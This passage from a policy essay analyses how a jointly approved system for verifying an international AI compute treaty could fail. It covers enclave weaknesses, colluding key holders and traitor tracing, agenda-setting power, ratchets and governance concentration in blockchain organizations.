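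In December 2025, AMD released fixes for a different flaw that requires physical access, although it considered that flaw out of scope as well (AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). A technical paper from Intel (2026) describes a stronger memory mode that detects altered data, but only some chips support it, and detecting alterations does not by itself prevent someone from reading the data. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* described another flaw, which lets a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestations. After a researcher reported extracting a key from an older Intel chip in March 2026, Intel (2026) replied that the test machines lacked the latest fixes and were badly configured. An approver can refuse attestations from firmware below a chosen version, but this does not remove the weakness behind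 TEE.fail, which is in the chips themselves.

The clearest change has been in how operators use enclaves. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every blockchain network that published a response either already screened the people running its machines or started to. Intel has specified a way for a data centre's operator to sign for each processor in its custody, but had not released the tools when the article appeared. The Proof of Cloud project sends people to confirm where a machine is. A signature from B would not reassure A, who worries about B itself, but joint visits by inspectors from A and C might. The visits would have to continue after installation, because B could otherwise tamper with the machine once the inspectors had left.

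According to the same article, adding machines makes false answers easier to detect but secrets easier to steal. If B's query runs on an Intel machine and an AMD machine in different hands, one honest machine is enough to expose a false answer. However, both machines hold B's log, so a thief can steal it from whichever is weaker. Splitting the log between them by multiparty computation would solve this, but with the slowdown already described.

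### Collusion that leaves no evidence

Colluders who use separate signatures leave a file that identifies them, and B might get it from a defector years later. In *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem constructed the first threshold signatures that both identify their signers and let them renew their key shares.

Joint decryption may leave no trace. If A, C and D have a copy of B's encrypted log, they can decrypt it in private without changing the encrypted file. B would find out only if someone revealed it or if A acted on information it could have learned only from the log.

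They could also sell the ability to read B's logs. Confiscating the shares from the buyer would not reliably identify the sellers. In the earlier example, the parabola 7 + 3x + 2x² gave the five approvers the shares 12, 4, 0, 0 and 4. Any three approvers can work out the whole curve, so A, B and C could calculate the shares of D and E, sell those two along with C's, and let D and E take most of the blame. A better option for them would be to sell the secret itself, the number 7, which doesn't identify anyone. Boneh, Partap and Rotem call this a risk-free profit.

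Their remedy adapts traitor tracing, which originally served to find out whose key was inside a pirate decoder for encrypted discs. They suppose that at least k approvers have built a decoder, a program that turns encrypted logs into readable ones, and that a whistleblower hands it over. The code may be too scrambled to understand, so investigators only feed it encrypted texts and watch what comes out. One of the main methods works roughly like this:

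1. At the start, each approver's key material gets its own long, hidden pattern of red and blue marks.
2. To test one position in the pattern, investigators send the decoder a specially malformed text, to which red and blue keys react differently.
3. They repeat this for every position and write down the colours they observe.
4. They compare the result with each approver's pattern.

A decoder built by A, C and D can show red only where at least one of them has red. If the pattern is long enough, the decoder's pattern will therefore resemble that of at least one of them far more than chance would explain, however they mix their keys. Encrypted texts stay short under this scheme, but the key shares are large.

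Naming one culprit may be enough to deter a company, but A might let D take the blame for all three. *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Zhandry, 2026) proves that, with all existing techniques, naming nearly all of the k culprits requires ciphertexts that grow at least in proportion to k. This growth is a burden for a committee of hundreds but not for three approvers. The paper also gives methods for other access structures, which a rule such as "both rivals plus one" would need.

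In the original schemes, only the holder of a secret tracing key can do the tracing, so if A held the key, it could protect its allies. *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption* (Canard, Papon and Phan, 2025) proposes schemes that let anyone trace, which would suit rivals much better.

A single approver might instead sell a partial decoder that works once the buyer supplies two more approvers' contributions. In a large group, such a decoder can be untraceable if it accepts only the exact number of missing contributions, because investigators can't find a combination that makes it work. With five approvers there are only ten pairs to try, so honest approvers who agreed to help could test them all. *Traceable Secret Sharing*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, covers the similar case of people who sell too few shares to reveal a stored secret.

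### Rented and promised keys

Colluding approvers can avoid tracing by keeping the decoder and renting out its use. The buyer sends them an encrypted log, and they send back the contents. Because they see every request, they can recognize a malformed test and shut down the service. Boneh and colleagues expect some buyers to refuse this offer, since the sellers would read the message first and could exploit it. That would defeat the buyer's purpose in a sealed-bid auction, but a state that wanted to know the size of B's training runs would probably mind much less if D knew it too.

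An approver can also promise its signature in advance. In return for a supply of chips, C might secretly agree to sign whatever A proposes for three years. C could make the promise binding by putting its key in an enclave with a program that signs anything A sends. The devices in the data centres would still count C as a separate approver.

Several defences would help a little:

- The approvers could sign only in person, at meetings where the others inspect the signing equipment. This is practical for five parties and a few new queries a year, and it would stop C from leaving its key in an automatic enclave, but not from keeping a promise.
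- They could hide who signed from everyone but a tracer, as Boneh and Komlo proposed in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, so that A couldn't check whether C had kept its side of the bargain. But C could probably prove its vote to A by handing over its records of the signing session. Secrecy would also prevent E from noticing that C always voted with A.
- B could store decoy logs next to the real one, all correctly encrypted, and record a sealed note of which is genuine. A rented decoder would have no reason to reject them. If A's diplomats later complained about a training run that existed only in a decoy, B would know that a quorum had colluded, though not which approvers were in it.
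- B could encrypt its log twice, as described earlier, with the inner key held only by the enclave.

The inner layer is the most dependable of these because it works even if no one detects the collusion. But it depends on the enclave that would protect B's secrets from A. B itself may be able to break that enclave, so A cannot trust it to stop B from distorting the truth.

### Whether rivals would collude

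A and B have strong reasons not to help each other, so their signatures are probably the most independent pair available to the treaty. Neither could easily sway the other with court orders or grants. But this rivalry protects B only if the rule requires both of them to sign. Under a 3-of-5 rule, A can bypass B and look for two weaker partners.

The both-rivals rule also protects only the rivals. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union, though Cold War rivals, submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let them keep their nuclear weapons while other members promised not to acquire any. A and B could find a similar common interest in keeping C behind. If they wanted to list every training run in C's data centres, they would need only one more signature, which they could get from D because it is subject to A's courts. C and E could refuse to sign, but they couldn't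 stop the query. A and B could also agree to weaken a query that had become inconvenient for both of them, and D's firms would be glad to sign.

C could ask for a rule that every query must run in all data centres and that every approver must get the same answers. A and B would then have to expose themselves to expose C. That would deter crude attempts, but a query can single out a country without naming it, for example by covering only a type of chip that nobody else uses. C would be safer if its log had a separate lock that only C's key could open. B would demand the same, and either country could then use its lock to hide a dangerous training run.

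## Whether joint approval decentralizes the power to set rules

Suppose the inspectors find no hidden links, and A, B, C, D and E really are five separate decision-makers. A supporter of joint approval could then argue as follows:

1. Whoever can change the queries controls what the verification system discloses.
2. No approver can change the queries alone.
3. So control over disclosure is dispersed among the approvers.

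The first premise is mostly right, but a query's answer also depends on which machines the query covers. In the plan that Aarne and Petrie describe, an international body would decide which chips matter for AI and keep a registry of those chips and their data centres. If that body removed B's newest chip from the list, the yes-or-no query would miss every run on that chip, even though the query itself had not changed.

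The second premise holds for any threshold above one, provided the approvers are independent and the devices work. But it covers only changes to the query. Under the both-rivals rule (A, B and at least one of C, D and E), B alone can keep the current query in force. If B trains its models just below the limit, this veto is all the control it needs.

Requiring joint approval prevents any one party from changing the queries alone, but that doesn't establish that it decentralizes the power to set rules. Two states might still decide everything between them, or one party might write every proposal while the others can only approve or reject it.

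### Seven powers

Power over the ruleset is really a bundle of at least seven powers, and a treaty can distribute each of them differently. Under the both-rivals rule, the five approvers might hold them like this:

| Power | Who holds it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a query | All five on paper; in practice A, B and D, which have the engineers | The others can refuse the draft |
| Approve it | A and B, with one of C, D and E | A and B must agree |
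| Block it | A alone, B alone, or C, D and E together | The old query stays in force |
| Amend the approval rule | A and B with one other, unless the treaty demands more | Only what the treaty makers built into the devices |
| Appoint approvers | The treaty makers at first; later, whoever can amend the rule | Each approver still chooses its own officials |
| Run the infrastructure | A, B, C and the firms behind D, together with the chip makers | Attestation and inspections |
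| Leave | A and B; C at a higher cost | Loss of the others' cooperation |

A and B are strong in every row. E has a formal right to draft, but its signature is seldom decisive. Threatening to resign its seat would give it no leverage, because it has no data centres to withdraw.

If a system only answers queries, a state can leave it by no longer answering. Leaving takes longer if the chips themselves enforce the rules. According to Aarne and Petrie, a state that can make its own chips could gradually build new ones without the guarantee processor, which would give the other states time to react. No state currently has a complete supply chain for frontier chips. If A comes closest to having one and C buys all its chips from A, then A can credibly threaten to leave unless the others accept its draft, but C can't.

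### Take-it-or-leave-it offers

A party that controls the drafting can get much of what it wants even if it can't approve anything alone. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modeled this for local budgets in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. An official who wants to spend as much as possible, such as a school superintendent, proposes a level of spending. Residents vote yes or no, and if they vote no, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law. Nobody else can make a proposal, so the residents can't hold out for the amount they prefer most.

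The same reasoning applies to disclosure. Suppose it is measured on a scale from 0 (nothing leaves the data centre) to 10 (the full log leaves). The current rule is at 2, the approver with the deciding vote prefers 5, and the drafter prefers 9. If the approver judges a rule only by its distance from 5, they will accept anything closer to 5 than the current rule, up to almost 8. The drafter therefore proposes 7.9, and the approver accepts it.

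The result depends heavily on the rule in force:

| Rule in force | What the approver would accept | Best result for the drafter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything between 0 and 10 | 9 |
| 2 | Anything between 2 and 8 | Almost 8 |
| 4 | Anything between 4 and 6 | Almost 6 |
| 6 | Anything between 4 and 6 | 6, by proposing nothing |

The worse the fallback is for the approver, the more the drafter can demand. Voters can therefore be better off if the proposer may impose some taxes without asking them, a result Romer and Rosenthal call seemingly perverse. Suppose the drafter could raise disclosure from 2 to 4 on its own authority. The approver would then accept nothing above 6, because refusing would lead to 4. It would end up one step from its ideal instead of three, although it had given up part of its right to consent.

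The fallback may also be a historical accident. In Oregon, school boards needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal base, which grew by 6% a year from a figure based on each district's 1916 spending. Romer and Rosenthal suggested the state as a test of their model because the base varied widely between districts for reasons unrelated to current needs. A limit of 10^26 operations could likewise become outdated within a few years.

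The model covers a single vote in which the drafter knows what everyone wants and nobody trades favours. It also assumes that only the drafter can make proposals, which a treaty can avoid. If the deciding approver could submit its own draft, it would propose 5, and the drafter would accept because 5 is closer to 9 than 2. A veto also limits the drafter. If B must consent too and prefers 3, nothing above 4 can pass, which protects B and, in this example, also benefits the approver who prefers 5.

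### Proposals in several rounds

Approvers who think ahead might seem harder to exploit, especially when they can vote more than once. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, show that this is often false. One of their examples fits a 3-of-5 rule under which A writes the proposals, A always votes for them and B always votes against. A then needs two votes from C, D and E, who rank the current rule and three possible drafts as follows:

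| Approver | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Current rule | Draft 3 | Draft 2 | Draft 1 |
| D | Draft 2 | Draft 1 | Current rule | Draft 3 |
| E | Draft 1 | Current rule | Draft 3 | Draft 2 |

A likes draft 3 best, then draft 2, then draft 1. It may make three proposals before a deadline, and each competes with whichever rule won the previous vote. D and E prefer draft 1 to the current rule, C and D prefer draft 2 to draft 1, and C and E prefer draft 3 to draft 2. A therefore proposes draft 1, then draft 2, then draft 3, and approvers who don't consider later votes would pass all three.

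At the first vote, C and E accept draft 1 even though they can foresee that it will lead to draft 3. If they rejected it, A would still have two proposals left, enough to get from the current rule to draft 2, which they both like less than draft 3. A ends up with draft 3, its favourite, which C, D and E all consider worse than the rule they started with. The three could promise each other to reject everything, but at the last vote D and E would gain by breaking the promise and accepting draft 1.

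Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the proposer always gets its favourite outcome if the problem is "manipulable". A problem is manipulable if, for every outcome except the proposer's favourite, there is an alternative that both the proposer and a majority prefer. Problems with three or more independent dimensions almost always meet this condition, and a query has at least four: how detailed the answers are, which runs it covers, how often it is asked, and who receives the answers. Side payments, such as chips or aid, make any problem manipulable under any voting rule that gives no individual a veto.

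A veto for B would therefore block this route, which is a better argument for vetoes than the usual appeal to sovereignty. Removing the deadline would also help, because earlier research found that unlimited chances to reconsider severely limit a proposer's power. Rotating the chair may not help, because the last proposer was effectively a dictator in a model of pork-barrel spending that Ali and colleagues cite. All these results assume that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, so a real chair would get less of what they want than the chair in the theorem.

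### Who can write a query

A right to submit drafts is of little use to a party that can't write one. Aarne and Petrie point out that the rules would have to describe technology that even its developers don't fully understand. A useful query about training has to fit the chips, the network and the format of the logs, and most people who know these things work for the firms behind D or for the governments of A and B. E could object to a draft much more easily than it could write a better one.

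Expertise can concentrate drafting among a few people even when anyone may propose a change, as in Ethereum. Thousands of people have joined the public discussions about changes to the network, but Fracassi, Khoja and Schär found in *Decentralized Crypto Governance* that ten people proposed 68% of the core changes that were implemented. For each version of the software that runs the network, about ten people made 80% of the changes. The concentration has slowly declined. These figures mean that everyone else mostly chose among the ideas of a few people, though they don't prove that those few got their way at anyone else's expense, since a small group of skilled people may write proposals that everybody wants.

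*Ethereum Decentralization Through the Lens of New EIP Author Share*, by the industry research firm Four Pillars, suggests part of the reason. Core proposals require deep knowledge of the network and the history of earlier standards, while application standards are easier to write and have drawn more newcomers. A treaty could follow the example of application standards by providing a simple query language, with ready-made parts for counting runs, adding up operations and rounding answers. E could then combine parts that others had already checked. However, whoever designed the language would determine which questions E could ask in it.

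The approvers could also pay for a shared drafting office that must write a query for any of them on request. Its staff would need access to realistic logs, and A would probably worry that some of them worked for B. Still, the office would cost little compared with the data centres, and it would increase E's influence more than a second vote would.

### Changing the approval rule

A group that can amend the approval rule can gain the system's other powers by changing the approvers or the thresholds. Requiring the system's strictest threshold for such changes does not stop a group that is already large enough to meet it.

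Suppose keyholders A through E operate under a 3-of-5 rule that covers every change, including amendments to the rule itself. A, a state, persuades C and D to sign an update that replaces B and E with two of A's own agencies. A then controls three of the five keys and can approve every later change without C or D, so a single agreement has given it permanent control. C and D should anticipate this, but A could replace B and E in separate updates a year apart, each with a plausible reason.

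One protection is to require an approver's own consent before the others can remove it or weaken its vote. The UN Charter protects the five permanent members of the Security Council this way, since no amendment can take effect until all five have ratified it. Those seats still belong to the main victors of the Second World War. AI may change the ranking of states much faster than it has changed since 1945, and an approver that had fallen far behind would keep its veto while a new leader had none. A milder protection is for the device to wait two years after the signatures appear in the public ledger before applying any change to the list of approvers, which would give B time to protest, bargain or prepare to leave.

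Neither protection applies at the factory, where Aarne and Petrie expect the manufacturer to put the first approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor. The next generation of chips could be made with a different list of keys, and the change would not need the old approvers' signatures. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. A state that controlled production could therefore replace the approvers for all important hardware within about four years, without an update or a vote. The other parties would need inspectors at the assembly line who checked the list of keys as carefully as the tamper protection.

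### Rules about future rules

The parties could try to prevent some changes entirely by setting permanent limits on later rulesets, as in Dalrymple's original idea for the hardware. Aarne and Petrie think such limits would make k-of-n rules easier to accept, because a state without a veto would have less to fear from the majority. Their example of a limit the parties would want to write down is that future rulesets should not advantage or disadvantage particular states.

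A device can't enforce that sentence. Even if every query ran in all data centres and every approver got the same answers, the effects could be very unequal. For example, if A had forty data centres and C had only one, national totals would hide A's individual sites but expose C's. The approvers could instead demand that a query reveal the same amount about everyone, but then they could never ask about an activity only one state carries on, such as a dangerous training programme.

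A fair limit can also become unfair as circumstances change. A limit of 10^26 operations might treat A and B alike in 2027. If B's researchers then found a way to train equally capable models with a fifth of the computation, the same limit would bind only A. A device could not distinguish a fair correction from an attack on B if the approvers set a new limit of 2 × 10^25 for B, unless it also had their reasons.

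A more general obstacle is Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. Petrie and Aarne mention this limit in connection with checking AI workloads and are unsure how much it matters there. It would certainly matter for a device that had to judge whatever program a future majority might submit. The device could avoid the problem by restricting what programs can do, for example with a fixed limit on the length of answers, which requires no analysis of the code.

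A ratchet is a simpler kind of permanent rule, under which changes can go in only one direction. Aarne and Petrie consider a ratchet that would let the rules on limit-enforcing chips become more permissive but never stricter. The makers could achieve this by leaving updates voluntary, because owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. Owners would not have to fear that a later update would make their chips report to a foreign government. But the approvers could not tighten the rules in response to evidence of a new danger, and owners would have no reason to install a fix for a loophole that benefited them.

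Aarne and Petrie describe a situation where such a ratchet might make sense. A serious accident convinces governments that advanced AI is dangerous, but nobody knows how dangerous. New chips then start with a ban on all large workloads, and the approvers gradually add exceptions for kinds of work they find safe. Better algorithms would eventually make even small workloads risky, and the ratchet would prevent the approvers from lowering the size limit.

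For a system that answers queries, the equivalent would be a ratchet that allows changes to reduce disclosure but never increase it. A device could enforce this without understanding the new query, by letting the new program read only the old query's answer and not the log. Anyone who received the old answer could have done the same calculation, so the new query can't reveal anything more. The approvers could replace a list of runs with a count, for example. They could not lower the limit from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 operations, because knowing that no run exceeded the first limit doesn't show whether any exceeded the second. B would strongly favor this ratchet. It would also give lasting power to whoever negotiated the first ruleset, since their successors could only reduce what it discloses.

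### Making rules and enforcing them

People had similar hopes that blockchains would replace banks and other central authorities with a network that enforces rules impartially. Lehdonvirta (2016), in *The blockchain paradox*, objected that enforcing rules is different from making them, and that people still write the protocol that Bitcoin's network enforces. At the time, a small team of developers released each new version, and the heads of a few mining pools (groups that combine their computers to process transactions) had great influence. When the community split over how large each block of transactions should be, it had no formal procedure for settling the dispute. Unhappy users could start a rival version, but most people want to be on the network that everyone else uses.

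A signature threshold enforces the approvers' decisions in the same way. The five approvers together are still a governing authority, whatever cryptography they use, and somebody has to settle how they propose, argue and decide. Verification research often doesn't address this. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, divides an international AI agreement into rules, institutions and technical mechanisms, but analyses only the mechanisms' technical feasibility.

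Lehdonvirta went further, arguing that once a group has solved its governance problem, it no longer needs a blockchain. If the members trust some process to make the rules, they may as well trust a central party to enforce them. His model is SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. Its member banks own it and elect the board that ultimately makes its rules, and a central computer system applies those rules.

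This second step is less convincing for rival states. A and B might accept a council in which each has a veto but still refuse to let its staff operate a machine that could override the veto. Petrie and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to find a third party that all the major powers would trust to inspect and enforce. Joint keys let A and B agree on a procedure without having to agree on an operator. Banks that share courts and regulators need this much less.

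### Votes in blockchain organizations

Voting power can also be concentrated in blockchain organizations that have formally spread it out. In a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), token holders vote on changes to the organization's programs. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 large DAOs and found that the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 of them. *Who to regulate*, a European Central Bank working paper by Born, Gati and colleagues, looked at four DAOs in 2022 and 2023 and found that the top 100 holders had over 80% of the tokens in each. The researchers couldn't identify about a third of the leading voters.

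These percentages are of little use for judging a treaty. Anyone can buy tokens, most holders are anonymous, and many don't vote, whereas the treaty has five known approvers with fixed votes and a strong interest in the outcome. With only five keys, power is also highly concentrated from the start.

How the concentration arises is more relevant. Pahari and colleagues trace part of it to measures the organizations adopted for security or convenience. At Curve, members who want the most votes must lock up their tokens for four years, so nobody can buy control for a day and then sell the tokens. The lock seems to work, since no organization in the study that used one had suffered that kind of attack. But members dislike losing access to their money, so many hand their tokens to a company called Convex, which locks them, passes on most of the profits and keeps the votes. Convex now has 53% of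 the voting power at Curve. A treaty that required guarded signing sites and a permanent technical staff could have a similar effect if E couldn't afford them and accepted A's offer to help.

Delegation can also hide who is in control. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) studied Uniswap, a trading protocol in which the venture capital firm a16z was an early investor. Members could give their votes to a delegate who looked independent but belonged to a network of a16z affiliates that voted the same way. Bloc C is most exposed to this, because its member states would probably leave technical votes to a small expert office, and some of the experts might come from A.

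### What a veto still protects

A blocking power still has value. Suppose A prefers 9 on the disclosure scale. If A controlled the system alone, B's data centres would have to disclose at level 9. If A needed approval only from the approver who prefers 5, it would get a level of almost 8. If it also needed B's approval, it would get less than 4. B would prevent most of the intrusion without proposing anything, and for a state that mainly fears espionage, this is most of what it wants from the treaty.

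Joint approval also prevents any participating state, however powerful, from suddenly abandoning an enforced ruleset, because none can rewrite it alone. Aarne and Petrie count this among the main advantages of such a ruleset. A state that is losing ground in AI would keep some say over how others use the technology. Without that say, it might feel pressure to use its military strength while it still had the advantage. This benefit is weaker when the system only answers queries.

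The realistic alternative to joint approval may be a single controller. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine how the United States could, within about a year, start checking where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. The US export-control agency, or exporters and accredited auditors, could carry out the checks. Avellar and Grunewald add that the same methods could help monitor future international agreements. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a US proposal that would require continuous licences for the chips behind frontier models, with location checks to detect unauthorized use abroad. Under arrangements like these, one government would hold nearly every power in the table, and B could only comply, cheat or make its own chips.

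A central international body could set the rules instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a technical body would judge whether the available verification methods are good enough. If they weren't, the chips would have to stay switched off. The body could also restrict how chips operate. It could react to a new danger much faster than five approvers with vetoes, but it would have far more discretion, and whoever appointed its members would gain much of the power that joint approval is meant to divide.

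Compared with either alternative, requiring both rivals to approve changes spreads the power to refuse them quite well, at least between A and B, but it spreads the power to write the rules much less. Open drafting, a shared technical staff and protection against removal would help spread that power, but a treaty could easily require the signatures without including any of these measures.

### People without keys

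Most people affected by the queries would have no key. Small states might have a share in C's key, but it would give them little influence. If C had nine member states that decided by majority, and every vote were a coin toss, a given member would change the final outcome in fewer than 2% of votes under the both-rivals rule. These states may still be affected by the outcome, for example if the approvers decide to monitor chips in smaller countries more closely.

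Users are in a worse position because a veto protects only the party that holds it and people whose interests that party happens to share. The approvers may all agree to a query that harms users. A log of AI workloads can include the name of the user who ordered each job. Suppose A and B both want to know which of their citizens use foreign models to write about politics. They need one more signature, and C might give it because its own government is curious too. The query would then meet every requirement for joint approval.

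E could represent some of these people, but someone has to tell it what they want. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes using methods from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences. Affected groups would set minimum requirements that an AI system must meet before they authorize it, rather than simply voting for or against it. They would decide separately for each use, because people often repurpose AI systems.

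A public panel could choose such requirements for queries. Suppose the panel may pick five requirements, and 60% of its members care most about privacy while 40% care most about catching dangerous training. If each member votes for five and the most popular win, the privacy group chooses all five. A proportional voting method would let the privacy group choose three and the other group two. E could then publicly promise to sign only queries that meet all five requirements, but A and B could still ask C or D to sign instead.

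Some protections for users don't depend on anyone's vote. For example, the device could delete users' names from the log before any query reads it, and the makers could put this step in firmware that no update can change. This rule is narrow and fairly easy to specify, unlike a rule about fairness between states. The approvers could no longer trace a dangerous job to a person through the verification system, and would have to ask a court in the host country instead. Users would need someone to argue for this protection during the treaty negotiations, before the first devices are built.
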